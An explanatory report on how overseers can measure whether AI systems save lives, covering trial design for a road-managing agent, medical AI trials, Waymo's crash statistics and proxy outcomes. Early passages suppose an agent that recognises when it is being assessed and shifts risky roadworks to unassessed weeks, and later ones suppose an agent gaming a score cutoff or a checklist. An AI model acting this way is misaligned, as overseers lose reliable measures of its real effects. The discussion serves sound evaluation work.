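A supplier can install copies of an agent in every region on the same day, whereas a police chief can run only one force. If the whole country gets the agent at once, the overseer has no comparison regions and can only compare outcomes before and after installation. A driverless-car company can compare its cars with human drivers on the same streets, but if an agent manages every road, there are no unmanaged roads for comparison. The overseer therefore needs to arrange a lottery or a staggered start before the first installation. The same applies to major updates, because replacing the model everywhere at once starts a new treatment with no control group.

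Twenty regions run by copies of one agent may also provide less evidence than they seem to. If the copies share a memory and a budget, and move patrols between regions, the overseer is observing one large treated unit. Even separate copies are likely to make the same mistakes, so the result may be weak evidence about a different model.

The agent may also change what happens in the comparison regions. Suppose it diverts lorries over the border, so that deaths fall from 40 to 36 in its own region and rise from 40 to 44 next door. Comparing the two regions would show a gap of eight deaths, although no lives were saved overall. The comparison can also understate the agent's effect if neighbouring officials copy its best ideas, because deaths then fall in the comparison regions too. The overseer can choose more distant regions for comparison, and should check deaths in the neighbouring regions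 separately. In a trial, it may be better to randomly assign the agent to groups of connected regions.

Finally, the agent may know when it is being assessed. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could often distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, though not as well as people could. An agent in a switchback trial could easily tell when it was being assessed if it had access to the schedule. It could then postpone risky roadworks until the weeks when it was officially off, making the "on" weeks safer and the "off" weeks more dangerous. A human manager might do the same, but an agent that plans all the work can do it more thoroughly.

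It helps to hide from the agent which regions or weeks count towards the verdict, though it may work this out from contracts or news reports. A better protection is to assess all of its work, by counting every death in every month and continuing to count after the verdict.

### Medical AI and the choice of design

Medical researchers have used both strong and weak study designs to test similar AI systems. In 2022 Adams and colleagues reported on a system used at five American hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the main analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours were about 19% less likely to die in hospital than the others, after adjustment for how ill they were.

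Every patient in that analysis had an alert, so the study compared quick responses to alerts with slow or absent ones, rather than care with AI to care without it. Clinicians may respond faster on a well-staffed ward or when the diagnosis is obvious, and such patients could do better for those reasons. The researchers adjusted for what they had measured, but hospital records don't capture everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

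The Taiwanese trial reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) avoided this problem by randomising patients. In the alert group, doctors received a warning if an AI system judged from a heart tracing that a patient was at high risk of dying. The risk of death within 90 days was 17% lower in that group, with a plausible range from 1% to 30%. This is almost the same as the earlier headline figure, which did not come from a comparison of randomised groups.

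Trials like this were rare. Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had reducing deaths as its main aim. Several studies since then have measured deaths. The table gives the risk of death with AI relative to the risk without it, so 1 means no difference, though the studies measure relative risk in slightly different ways.

| System | How researchers formed the groups | Relative risk of death | Plausible range |
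|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts, 2022 | Quick response or not | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Heart-tracing alerts for risk of death, 2024 | At random | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Heart-tracing alerts for weak heart function, 2025 | At random | 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.17 |
| CONCERN warnings based on nurses' records, 2025 | At random, by hospital unit | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.78 |
| Cardiac arrest alerts, 2026 | Response within 24 hours or not | 0.65 | 0.32 to 0.98 |
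| Epic deterioration alerts, 2026 | Before and after | 0.82 | Not reported |

The 2025 heart-tracing trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, found practically no difference in deaths. This doesn't contradict the 2024 Taiwanese result, because the two systems looked for different problems, but it shows that success with one alert can't be assumed to carry over to another.

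CONCERN, the warning system from the trial in 74 hospital units, estimates a patient's risk from when and how often nurses check on the patient and write notes. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues first planned a non-randomised comparison, but switched to random assignment when they found that it was feasible (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). They counted 181 deaths among 33,024 hospital stays with the system and 265 among 27,869 without it. The results later appeared in *Nature Medicine*, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

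Researchers running a randomised trial still have to decide which deaths to count. Rossetti and colleagues counted a death only if it was the first serious event of the hospital stay, so they left out patients who developed sepsis or went to intensive care unexpectedly and then died. With the system, about 58 more patients went to intensive care unexpectedly than would have at the usual-care rate. Even if all 58 had died, that would explain less than half of the roughly 133 deaths that the system appears to have prevented. But sepsis was the first event for about 3,000 patients across both groups, and deaths among them could change the result in either direction.

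The researchers also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events. If a red warning prompted staff to discuss such an order earlier, this exclusion would have removed some dying patients from the group with the system. The trial is still much better evidence than a before-and-after study, but a count of all deaths among everyone admitted would make it easier to interpret.

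The 2026 study of cardiac arrest alerts, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, has the same weakness as the sepsis study. It counted the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert as the AI group, and the other 1,497 as "usual care". A patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond might therefore count against usual care. Only about 15 arrests occurred in the AI group and 31 in the usual care group, so a few such cases would make a large difference.

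Two groups of researchers studied the Epic alerts with different designs. Rutgers Health described a comparison of deaths at 11 hospitals before and after they introduced the system. The hospitals also sent out rapid response teams more often after the change, in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design at another hospital. The alert goes off when a patient's score passes a threshold, so they compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should be almost equally ill.

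According to The Hospitalist, Gallo and colleagues found that alerts cut the risk of an escalation in care, such as a transfer to intensive care, by 10.4 percentage points, but found no reduction in deaths. The study covered only four units, so it could have missed a real reduction in deaths. The region could use the same design if its agent improved every junction with a danger score above some cutoff. The result would apply only to junctions near the cutoff. Nobody, including the agent, should be able to push a junction's score across it.

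The Kenyan language model also looked better in the first study than in the later trial, though the two measured different things. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 patient visits with and without the model. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports that they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with it. The later trial measured whether treatment failed and found no clear benefit.

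### Testing an agent on old records

It would be cheaper and safer to find out how an agent would perform before letting it act. Off-policy evaluation attempts this by using records of decisions that someone else made under an old policy to estimate the results of a new one. A *policy* here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

A heat alert, for example, can prompt people to stay indoors and check on elderly neighbours, but if there are too many alerts, people may start ignoring them. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats deciding when to issue alerts as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a system learns from rewards which actions work best. Each day, the system uses the weather, the day of the week, the alerts already issued and the number it may still issue that summer to decide whether to issue another. Its reward depends on how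 many hospital admissions for heat it prevents.

To evaluate a new alert policy on old summers, the simplest method gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would have done. If officials issued alerts on a fifth of days of a certain kind, and the new policy always would, each such day with an alert counts five times and those without one count zero. For a whole summer, the weight is the product of the daily ratios:

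weight = (new probability ÷ old probability) on day 1 × the same ratio on day 2 × … × the same ratio on the last day

The average of hospital admissions multiplied by these weights is an estimate of what the new policy would have achieved.

The multiplication is why the error grows with the number of decisions. Suppose that on any day there is a 90% chance that officials did what the new policy would have done, and that there are records of 30,000 summers, or ten years from 3,000 counties:

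| Daily decisions | Chance that all of them match | Expected matches in 30,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | About 10,500 |
| 50 | 0.5% | About 155 |
| 153 (May to September) | 1 in 10 million | 0.003 |

Over a full summer, there would almost certainly be no usable record. If one did match, it would get a weight of about 10 million, and the whole estimate would depend on how many people went to hospital in one county in one year. Researchers call this problem the curse of horizon. The two policies would have to agree on 99% of days for even a fifth of the summers to match.

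Rare outcomes make the problem worse because non-events add so little information. For heat alerts, nearly all the records are of people who would not have gone to hospital under either policy. Hatamyar and Kreif (2023) faced the same difficulty in *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes*, which studies how to allocate health insurance in Indonesia to reduce infant deaths.

The alternative is to build a model of what happens after each decision and run the new policy in it. This suits heat alerts unusually well because an alert doesn't change the weather, so the analyst can replay real summers and model only how hospital admissions respond to heat and to recent alerts. *Scalable Counterfactual Risk Estimation for Rare Events in Longitudinal Data* (Yin, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used a method of this general kind to study suicide risk in records of about 130,000 people. Modeling outcomes this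 way avoids extreme weights, but every part of the model has to be right, and small errors in the predicted effect of each alert can add up over 153 days.

Both approaches need assumptions that the records can't fully confirm. Yin and colleagues list three, which for heat alerts mean:

- An alert that the new policy issues has the same effect as an identical one in the records.
- The records include everything that influenced both the officials' decisions and people's health. If forecasters issued alerts partly because they knew that a power cut was likely, and nobody wrote this down, alerts will seem to do less good than they did.
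- Officials sometimes took each action that the new policy would take in each situation. If they never issued alerts in May, the records can't show what a May alert would do.

The last assumption rules out most of what the region's agent would do. Officials' past road management records include many speed patrols, so off-policy evaluation might show whether the agent would send patrols to better places. It can't evaluate a plan that nobody had thought of before, because the records contain no examples of one.

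## A worked case: Waymo's claim to prevent serious injuries

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, makes the best-documented claim that an AI system prevents serious injuries on the road. Trips weren't randomly assigned to its cars or to human drivers, so the company compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo reports that they had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. These were still its latest figures in early December 2026.

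### How many crashes the claim rests on

An overseer can work out the crash counts from the published percentages. The more exact reduction is 94.8%, and if that equals 55 crashes, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about three. The city figures also fit a total of three. Phoenix's 89.5% reduction fits one serious crash where 9.5 were expected, and San Francisco's 93.9% fits two where 32.6 were expected. Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta each show a 100% reduction, so Waymo had no serious crashes there.

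Luck can't explain a gap this large. If the cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of three or fewer crashes when 58 are expected would be about two in a billion trillion. The size of the reduction is less certain, because it is based on only three crashes. That count is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the 95% range for the reduction is 85% to 99%. Even if the reduction were only 85%, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers.

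Waymo's count of serious crashes could still rise, because Waymo takes the severity of an injury from the police report and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publishing. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes (35 fewer) through December 2025, and 94% fewer (47 fewer) through March 2026. Both results imply three serious crashes, the same number as the figures through June. Waymo therefore seems to have added none in the first half of 2026, when human drivers would have had about 20. At Waymo's earlier rate, we would expect between one and two, with about a 20% chance of none. Chance may explain the lack of new cases, but some police reports may also have been late. Each late case that proves serious would lower the reduction by 1.7 percentage points.

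### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them for a comparison.

Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive, because taxi passengers tend to travel in dense districts, where crashes are more common. Waymo (2025) describes dividing the map into cells of about half a square mile and weighting the human crash rate in each by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. On data through July 2024, this raised the benchmark by 29% for crashes with any injury and 18% for crashes in which an airbag deployed. The adjustment is reasonable, but it also improves Waymo's result. By its latest figures, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than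 the adjusted benchmark. If the adjustment is still about 29%, the reduction would be 77% without it.

Waymo makes a second correction, raising the human figure to include injury crashes that the police never hear about. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, while Waymo has to report every alleged injury. Without this correction, the 82% would fall to 74%. The 32% estimate is national, and people in Phoenix may report more or fewer crashes than people elsewhere. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so if the police miss any of those, the 95% figure is too low.

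The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, or one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's records cover only its own vehicle in a collision, so the second rate is the fair comparison. In 2022 the police recorded 5.9 million crashes in the United States, involving 10.5 million vehicles, so dividing crashes by total miles makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they should.

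Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. The same rule applies to Waymo's cars and human drivers, but it would favour Waymo if its cars tended to brake in ways that made other drivers hit each other. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day its cars drive, because the mileage data are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so this could favour either side.

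Waymo has changed some of these rules after seeing results. In October 2024, partly in response to outsiders who examined its data, it began to count injuries of unknown severity, which added several crashes to its total. In the same release it introduced the location adjustment, which made its results more favorable. Both changes were defensible, and Waymo publishes the data needed to check them. An overseer who was paying for the result would still want someone outside Waymo to approve such changes before seeing their effect.

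The comparison group is all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones and people in old cars without automatic brakes. That is the right group for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces average driving. The comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car, and Waymo says that nobody has local mileage figures for sober drivers alone.

Insurance data do allow a comparison with newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than the newest ones (model years 2018 to 2021). For property damage, the figures were 88% and 86%. The injury figures imply that newer cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than average, so better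 cars explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. However, Waymo had just two injury claims, so its rate is uncertain.

The figure of 55 fewer crashes assumes that an average person would otherwise have driven every one of Waymo's miles, so it isn't a count of crashes Waymo prevented. Some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and taxis cover many miles between fares. If only half of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, people would have had 29 serious crashes over that half, and Waymo, which had three in total, prevented 26. The benefit would disappear only if fewer than one in 19 of Waymo's miles replaced human driving.

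### The insurance institute's check

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an independent study called *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo handles the reporting problem by adding missing crashes to the human total, whereas Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger removed from the companies' total the crashes that an ordinary driver would never have reported.

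IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers took the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and deleted hundreds of redundant records. They then dropped about a quarter of the reported crashes because the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash had occurred. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They decided yes if an airbag had deployed, and no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene.

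Only 22% of the crashes passed this test. Waymo's cars were in 89 of those, 64 of them with no human driver. The cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles, and their rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. That implies human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance, and chance alone could put the reduction anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%. Waymo's figure was 82%, and the close match is reassuring because the two methods correct for unreported crashes in opposite ways. The study still relied on Waymo for the cars' mileage and the written accounts of their crashes.

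The results varied a lot between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024, so the sample was small. In Waymo's own later figures, which cover 21 million miles in Austin, injury crashes were 84% below the benchmark.

The San Francisco result is harder to explain. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, but that figure covers a longer period and a different type of crash. Waymo also says that California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. But the same problem should affect Los Angeles, where the institute found a much larger reduction. An overseer should be cautious about applying the 68% figure to any particular city.

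IIHS criticized the federal data more than the cars. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Teoh and colleagues also concluded that coding the crash accounts by hand can't continue as fleets grow.

### What kinds of crash remain

Without mileage data, researchers can still compare types of crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examines whether driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. The study can therefore include every company that files reports, but it can't show who crashes more often, because the mix would be the same if driverless cars had half as many crashes of every type.

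Jang had a language model sort 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 into the categories that federal researchers use for a national sample of police-reported crashes. Because the companies report minor incidents that people don't, Jang tried several rules for which incidents to include and accepted only the two differences that held under every rule. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The result for turning crashes is weaker, because the federal reports have no field that could confirm how well the model recognised them.

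Driverless cars also rarely run into the car in front. Jang estimates that they hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle rear-ends them, compared with 100 for human drivers. A car that braked too sharply could produce the same pattern by getting hit more often, but Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven ones. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often. Together, those rates imply a ratio of about 15 to 100, close to Jang's estimate, although both studies use the same federal reports.

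Waymo's own breakdown has a similar pattern. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected. This difference is useful evidence about the cause, because a benchmark that was too high would exaggerate the reduction in every type of crash. Waymo's reduction is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, where the other driver is most likely to be the one who fails to stop.

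The language model was less reliable about who hit whom. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. The companies write these accounts, and the model tended to adopt their framing despite instructions to consider only the point of contact. Jang used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result instead. An overseer who asks one AI system to summarise another's reports could easily be misled in the same way.

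Jang also measured the effect of empty cars. A taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, and just over half the driverless crashes involved such a car. Someone was injured in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash hurts someone, but they may not account for 42% of Waymo's overall reduction.

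Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It adds that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%. That is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the result, though they probably explain some of it.

The overseer can test how much these objections matter by adjusting the 95% figure for them. The calculation below is only a rough guide, because it takes the location adjustment and the effect of empty cars from data on injuries of any severity, and the effect of newer cars from insurance claims.

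| Change to the comparison | Waymo's serious crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| No adjustment for location | 3 | 45 | 93% |
| Human drivers all in newer cars | 3 | 46 | 94% |
| Waymo's cars never empty | 4.7 | 58 | 92% |
| All three changes | 4.7 | 36 | 87% |

Even with all three changes and the least favourable count that chance plausibly allows, the reduction would be about 62%. The 95% figure could therefore change a lot, but the conclusion that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer serious crashes on these streets would still hold.

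### Why Waymo gives no separate result for deaths

Waymo's figure for serious crashes includes deaths. If the figure left them out, a system that killed people but rarely injured them would look safe. But Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference.

A rough calculation supports this. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US traffic death rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.2, human drivers would have had about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so the figure for city streets could be somewhat different.

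About three of Waymo's crashes were serious, so between zero and three could have been fatal. Three deaths would put Waymo roughly level with human drivers. Even zero deaths would narrowly miss the 2.5% standard for false positives, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 3.7% chance of recording none. RAND found the same limit when it calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to meet a slightly looser standard.

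With one death, Waymo would need about 460 million miles to meet the 2.5% standard. Quartz (2026) puts its total through March at more than 220 million. Waymo was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so it could reach 460 million around the middle of 2027. Until then, the evidence that Waymo prevents deaths has to come from the fall in serious injuries and from other sources, such as simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes.

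### New software and new roads

The 271.3 million miles cover many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo combines them because dividing three serious crashes among dozens of releases would leave too few to estimate the risk of each one. But as Jang's paper on insurance pricing points out, human drivers' habits change gradually, while a software release can change the risk of a whole fleet at once.

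The worse a software release is, the sooner the crash count would reveal it. At 17 million miles a month, cars as dangerous as human drivers would have three or four serious crashes a month, instead of Waymo's usual one about every five months, so someone would notice quickly. If a release only doubled the risk, there would be four or five serious crashes a year instead of two or three. Confirming that increase with 80% power would take about four years, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then.

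Judging Waymo's safety in a new city is similarly difficult. Insurers use credibility theory, which takes a weighted average of a place's own record and the average for similar places, much like the earlier correction for regression to the mean. Using 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four cities, Jang estimated that a city's own record should get a weight of only 12% to 46%. A city that Waymo has just entered has no record, so the insurer has to rely entirely on data from places with different streets and weather. For example, Waymo's figures so far include no appreciable driving in snow.

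Freeways are another gap in the record. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. They had continued after Waymo took corrective steps following similar incidents in May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the second time that year that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway rides in California. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*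 (2026) reports that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

The freeway incidents don't contradict the 95% figure, which covers only surface streets. More miles on those streets wouldn't have revealed the freeway problem. Even an injury count that included freeways would leave out a car that drives into a closed work zone without hitting anyone, so a regulator who watched only that count wouldn't have learned of the fault until a worker was hurt.

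## Using near misses, proxies and simulation when deaths are too few

The example region needs 4.6 years to confirm a 20% cut in deaths because it takes that long to reach about 184 expected deaths. If cameras at its junctions recorded 100 near misses a day, they would record 184 in two days. Average traffic speed gives data even faster, since every passing car supplies a measurement, and a simulator can run a million journeys overnight. An overseer can use any of these in place of deaths, but the answer will be right only if the link to deaths still holds while the agent is at work.

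### What a proxy has to capture

A proxy outcome is a more frequent or earlier measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. Average traffic speed is a good candidate proxy for road deaths. According to a rule of thumb from the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson, deaths change with roughly the fourth power of average speed. If traffic slows by 5%, deaths should fall to 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of their old level. The overseer could measure the drop in speed within weeks.

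This estimate is right only if the agent affects deaths entirely through traffic speed. Under the standard condition, which the statistician Ross Prentice gave in 1989, knowing whether a region had the agent should not help us predict its deaths once we know the proxy. An agent that slowed traffic but also removed pedestrian crossings would violate this condition, because more people would die than we would predict from speed alone. An agent that slowed traffic and also got ambulances to crashes sooner would violate it too, but in that case we would underestimate the benefit.

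Several proxies together can capture more of the effect than one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them according to how well they predict the final outcome:

1. The analyst takes records from places where the deaths are already known, and fits a formula that predicts deaths from short-term measures such as speed and seat-belt use.
2. In a trial of the agent, the analyst takes the same short-term measurements in regions with and without it.
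3. The analyst puts both sets of measurements into the formula. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect on deaths.

Suppose that, in the old records, traffic that is 1 mile per hour slower goes with 1.5 fewer deaths a year in a region, and seat-belt use that is 1 percentage point higher goes with 0.5 fewer. If the agent slows traffic by 2 miles per hour and raises seat-belt use by 4 percentage points, the index predicts 2 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 5 fewer deaths a year.

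The method needs three assumptions. The regions with and without the agent must be comparable, which assigning the agent by lottery achieves. The short-term measures must together meet Prentice's condition. And the formula must hold in the trial regions as it did in the old records. Athey and colleagues prove that you can't tell from the data used to calculate the index whether these assumptions are true.

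Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They fitted the formula in three places and applied it to a fourth, Riverside, using only the first 18 months of records there. The estimate came close to the programme's measured long-run effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller. This was a favourable test because all four places ran the same programme. They suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results, but no such library exists for agents that manage roads.

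An unmeasured cause can also make a proxy misleading. Careful drivers go more slowly, but they also maintain their brakes, so regions with slower traffic may have fewer deaths partly because of better brakes. An agent that only slowed traffic would then get credit for the effect of the brakes too. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes lead to overestimates even when the whole effect passes through the proxy. At worst, the proxy improves while the outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

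### When the proxy looked good and people died anyway

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. The researchers first gave patients a drug and then randomised only the 1,727 whose irregular beats it had suppressed (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Treatment had therefore already succeeded in every randomised patient, as measured by the proxy of irregular heartbeats.

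Over about the next ten months, 33 of 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died of an irregular heartbeat or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of 725 on a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%) had died from any cause, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

Irregular beats may have been partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them wouldn't repair the damage. That would explain a lack of benefit, but the drugs must also have harmed patients in some other way, which counting irregular beats couldn't detect. However, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied the result beyond the heart conditions the trial studied.

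The BetterBirth trial used a more reassuring proxy, which was whether staff did what the medical evidence recommends. The trial, reported in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017), enrolled almost 158,000 women at 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh. At half the facilities, chosen at random, coaches spent eight months encouraging staff to follow a checklist of practices such as washing their hands and giving oxytocin to prevent bleeding. After two months, staff at the coached facilities completed 73% of the practices that observers measured, compared with 42% at the others. But 15.1% of births at the coached facilities and 15.3% at the others were followed by a death, or by a serious complication for the mother.

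A later analysis shows that a surrogate index could have been badly wrong here. *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?* (Semrau, Miller and colleagues, 2020) examined 3,274 births at which observers recorded 18 practices. Each extra practice was associated with 22% lower odds that a baby born alive would die within a week. A year after the coaching began, staff at the coached facilities completed about three more of the 18 practices than staff elsewhere. Compounding the 22% reduction over those extra practices would have predicted that the coaching cut the odds of a newborn death by about 55%, but the trial found no significant difference.

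Part of the relationship arose because some babies died before staff could complete the practices. Among weighed babies, 20.7 per 1,000 died within a week, compared with 61.5 per 1,000 unweighed babies, because staff don't usually weigh a baby who has already died. Better-run facilities may also have completed more practices and saved more babies for separate reasons.

The BetterBirth researchers reject the idea that the practices are useless, since each has its own supporting evidence. They note that even coached staff washed their hands properly at only 35% of births, and may have lacked the skills or medicines to deal with complications. On that reading, coaching improved the practices that were easiest to change, and the total score counted every practice equally. An agent working through a road-safety checklist could easily raise its score in the same way, by completing the easiest items.

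BP used the rate of personal injuries as a proxy for safety at its Texas City refinery. It counted injuries to individuals from causes such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, the chair of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board says in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. Those injuries were rare at Texas City. But on 23 March 2005, liquid overfilled a drum there and shot out of its stack (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2025). The explosions that followed killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes the board's finding that, while attention was on the injury rate, the system for preventing major accidents "had serious deficiencies".

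The safety regulator similarly relied on injury rates, concentrating on plants where they were high. Oil & Gas Journal reports that it made only one planned inspection of Texas City's protections against major accidents, in 1998. EHS Today's *CSB* (2012) reports that, seven years after the explosion, the board's investigators found that companies and regulators had also judged offshore rigs by injury rates before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

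A useful proxy for explosions has to count events that share their causes, such as liquid rising above its safe level or an alarm failing to sound. Falls are a poor proxy because handrails and sturdy boots prevent them but don't stop a drum from overfilling. For the same reason, the region could learn almost nothing about the danger of a tunnel fire from a drop in minor collisions.

### Paying for clinic standards in Rajasthan

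The Utkrisht impact bond, announced in November 2017, was designed to use clinic quality as a proxy for deaths prevented. It aimed to save mothers and newborns in the Indian state of Rajasthan by improving up to 440 small private clinics. The UBS Optimus Foundation funded the work. The US Agency for International Development and the drug company Merck's programme for mothers agreed to pay up to $8 million, or about $18,000 per clinic, if the clinics met national quality standards. Independent assessors checked the clinics, and about 400 had passed by the time the bond ended. The forecast that the project could save up to 10,000 lives in five years came from a model, and no payment depended on it.

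Paying for standards made sense because deaths at a single clinic are too few to measure progress. A clinic with 500 births a year, where 200 mothers die per 100,000 births, will lose about one mother a year, so nobody can tell from its own death count whether its care has improved. An assessor can check whether it meets the standards in a day. Staff also control whether they meet the standards, whereas a death may result from poor nutrition or from care at another hospital. Investors could expect to be paid within a few years.

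The BetterBirth results, from a neighbouring state, appeared within weeks of the bond's announcement and undermined the assumption that better practice in a clinic leads to fewer deaths. Utkrisht differed from BetterBirth in that its standards also covered equipment and staffing, and it worked with private clinics rather than government ones. It may well have saved lives, but its funders paid for better clinics, so the payments aren't evidence of how many people survived as a result.

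The funders could have learned more at modest cost by randomly choosing which clinics started first and counting newborn deaths at all of them. At an average of 500 births a year per clinic and 20 newborn deaths per 1,000 births, 440 clinics would have about 4,400 deaths a year. That is enough to detect a 10% fall, before allowing for differences between clinics. They could still have paid for standards, then used the death counts to decide whether to pay for the same standards again.

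### Estimating crashes from near misses

Traffic researchers define a near miss by time. One common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their course and speed. Another is the time gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and a second arriving there. Researchers film a junction, track each vehicle with software, and record the smallest gap in each encounter.

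The simplest estimate multiplies the number of near misses by a ratio from other junctions, such as one crash per 10,000 near misses. A second approach treats a crash as an encounter in which the gap shrank to zero. The analyst measures how quickly encounters become rarer as the gap gets smaller, then uses extreme value theory to estimate how often it would reach zero. This needs no crash records, so it is useful for a newly rebuilt junction.

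These methods have predicted ordinary crashes fairly well. In 1985, Glauz, Bauer and Migletz reported that counts of certain traffic conflicts at junctions around Kansas City predicted average accident rates almost as accurately as past accidents did. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) applied extreme value theory to gaps between crossing vehicles at junctions with traffic lights and found a promising match with crash records, although the estimates were imprecise. They calculated that three to six weeks of filming would give about the same precision as four years of crash counts.

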